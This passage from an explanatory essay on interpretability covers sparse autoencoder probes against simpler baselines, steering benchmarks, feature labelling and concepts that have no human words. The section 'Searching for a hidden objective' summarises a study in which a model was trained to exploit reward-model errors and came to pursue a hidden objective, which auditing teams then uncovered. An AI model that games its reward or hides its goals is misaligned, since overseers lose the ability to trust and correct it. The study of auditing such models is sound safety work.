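Both predictions could easily have failed, so their success is stronger evidence than a plausible label would be. Predictions in general are less reliable. Across many pairs of latents, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier latent. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers.

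### Do simpler methods work better?

A researcher who wants to detect a known property can train an ordinary probe without an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For the autoencoder probes, they trained a linear probe on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

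They expected the latents to help most when the training data were poor. So they also ran tests with very few examples, with far more examples of one answer than the other, with deliberately wrong labels, and with test examples unlike the training data, such as translations.

Most of the comparisons simulated a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set, then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved results on separate test data. On average it didn't. In the tests with wrong labels or unfamiliar examples, which compared methods directly, the autoencoder probes usually did worse.

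In ordinary conditions, autoencoder probes that used only the last token of each text outperformed the baselines on just 2.2% of the datasets. Using latents from every token raised this share to 19.6% when the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines a better way to use every token, the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison. But they also note that even a model's true features might improve probes only slightly, so these results don't show that the latents are wrong.

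In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection in two versions of Google's Gemma-2. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder latents, and had another language model write 144 training examples per concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

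For steering, the model had to bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any rating was 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge constantly but ignores the instruction gets 0.

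| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The "difference between averages" is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. This subtraction did better than the latents at both detecting the concept and steering the model, but asking the model to include the concept steered it far better than either method. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering.

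The concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels, which seemed to give the autoencoders an advantage. But a language model had written those labels, and they often described particular tokens instead of broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on this possibility and describe their results as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used labelled data to choose and label latents in a new way, and these latents steered nearly as well as LoRA. The dictionaries therefore contained better directions for steering than the original labels had identified. The method of choosing latents seems to matter, since choosing them for detection hadn't improved steering in the original benchmark. But LoRA scored well below prompting in that benchmark, and needing labelled data removes one of the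 main attractions of autoencoders.

Simpler methods remain the better first choice for a property that researchers can already name. The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things the researchers hadn't rewarded.

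Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. These three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send it prompts.

The study shows that latents can help investigators discover something nobody has named in advance. It doesn't show how much they helped, because no two teams differed only in whether they could use an autoencoder. The training data also contained searchable text that explicitly described the errors. An objective that developed without such descriptions might be harder to discover, and internal features might then matter more.

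### The right label for a feature

Once researchers have found a useful feature, they have to put it into words. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English sentences with a score of 0.99, on the same scale as the detection scores above. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The label "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been clumsier, but it would have led people to expect this failure.

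Another latent from the same study identified text about Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Addition allows a stricter comparison, because researchers can check a description against every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. From examples in ordinary text, one latent had seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5". Across the full set of sums, the latent was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The first description is easier to understand and is true whenever the latent is active, but it wrongly predicts that the latent will also be active for 7 + 8.

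The precise description also reveals a step in the calculation. Before the activation function, a latent's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4).

Suppose a latent is active when this input is positive. If it is active for both sums on the left, it must also be active for at least one sum on the right, although neither of those is 5. So a latent can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers. The model first needs latents for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, whose results later latents can combine. The simpler label describes the result of this process but leaves out the step that produces it.

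Even here, the account doesn't predict every result. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, for 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

### How much detail should an explanation include?

Whole explanations involve the same trade-off between precision and readability. A full attribution graph can have millions of connections, so researchers remove the nodes that contribute least. For one prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reported how this affected the more lenient of the two scores described earlier:

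| Nodes left in the graph | Share explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A person can study 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but the smaller graph leaves out far more of the model's computation. To simplify graphs further, the researchers group latents by hand. In another acronym prompt, three latents responded to "digital" in different forms and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers treated the three latents as one.

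Grouping can also create a neat category that no single latent matches. The researchers took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a latent active for all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split the category by context. As with the base64 latents, the better level of detail depends on the question.

### Features without words

Even if we choose the right level of detail, we may not have words for what we find. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models have different concepts, so we need new words, both for model concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that we want to teach to models. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations, but specific enough to convey precise information.

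To show how this could work, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. Both words convey human concepts to the model. Teaching people a concept that only the model has is harder, because nobody can start by explaining it.

Lisa Schut and colleagues attempted this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished its preferred lines of play from worse alternatives. They kept those that seemed new compared with human games and that another version of the network could learn from example positions. With the second requirement, they checked that examples were enough to teach a concept before trying it on people.

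Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They had learned the concepts from examples, without names or definitions for them.

The study had only four players, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's unusual moves. The grandmasters could also have improved without learning the network's own concept, since a person and a network can reach the same move in different ways. An unfamiliar chess concept needn't be finer than the concepts players already use, because it might combine several of them. To test whether the grandmasters had learned the network's concept, researchers could ask them to sort new positions by whether it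 applies, including positions where it doesn't lead to the best move, and compare their answers with the network's activations.
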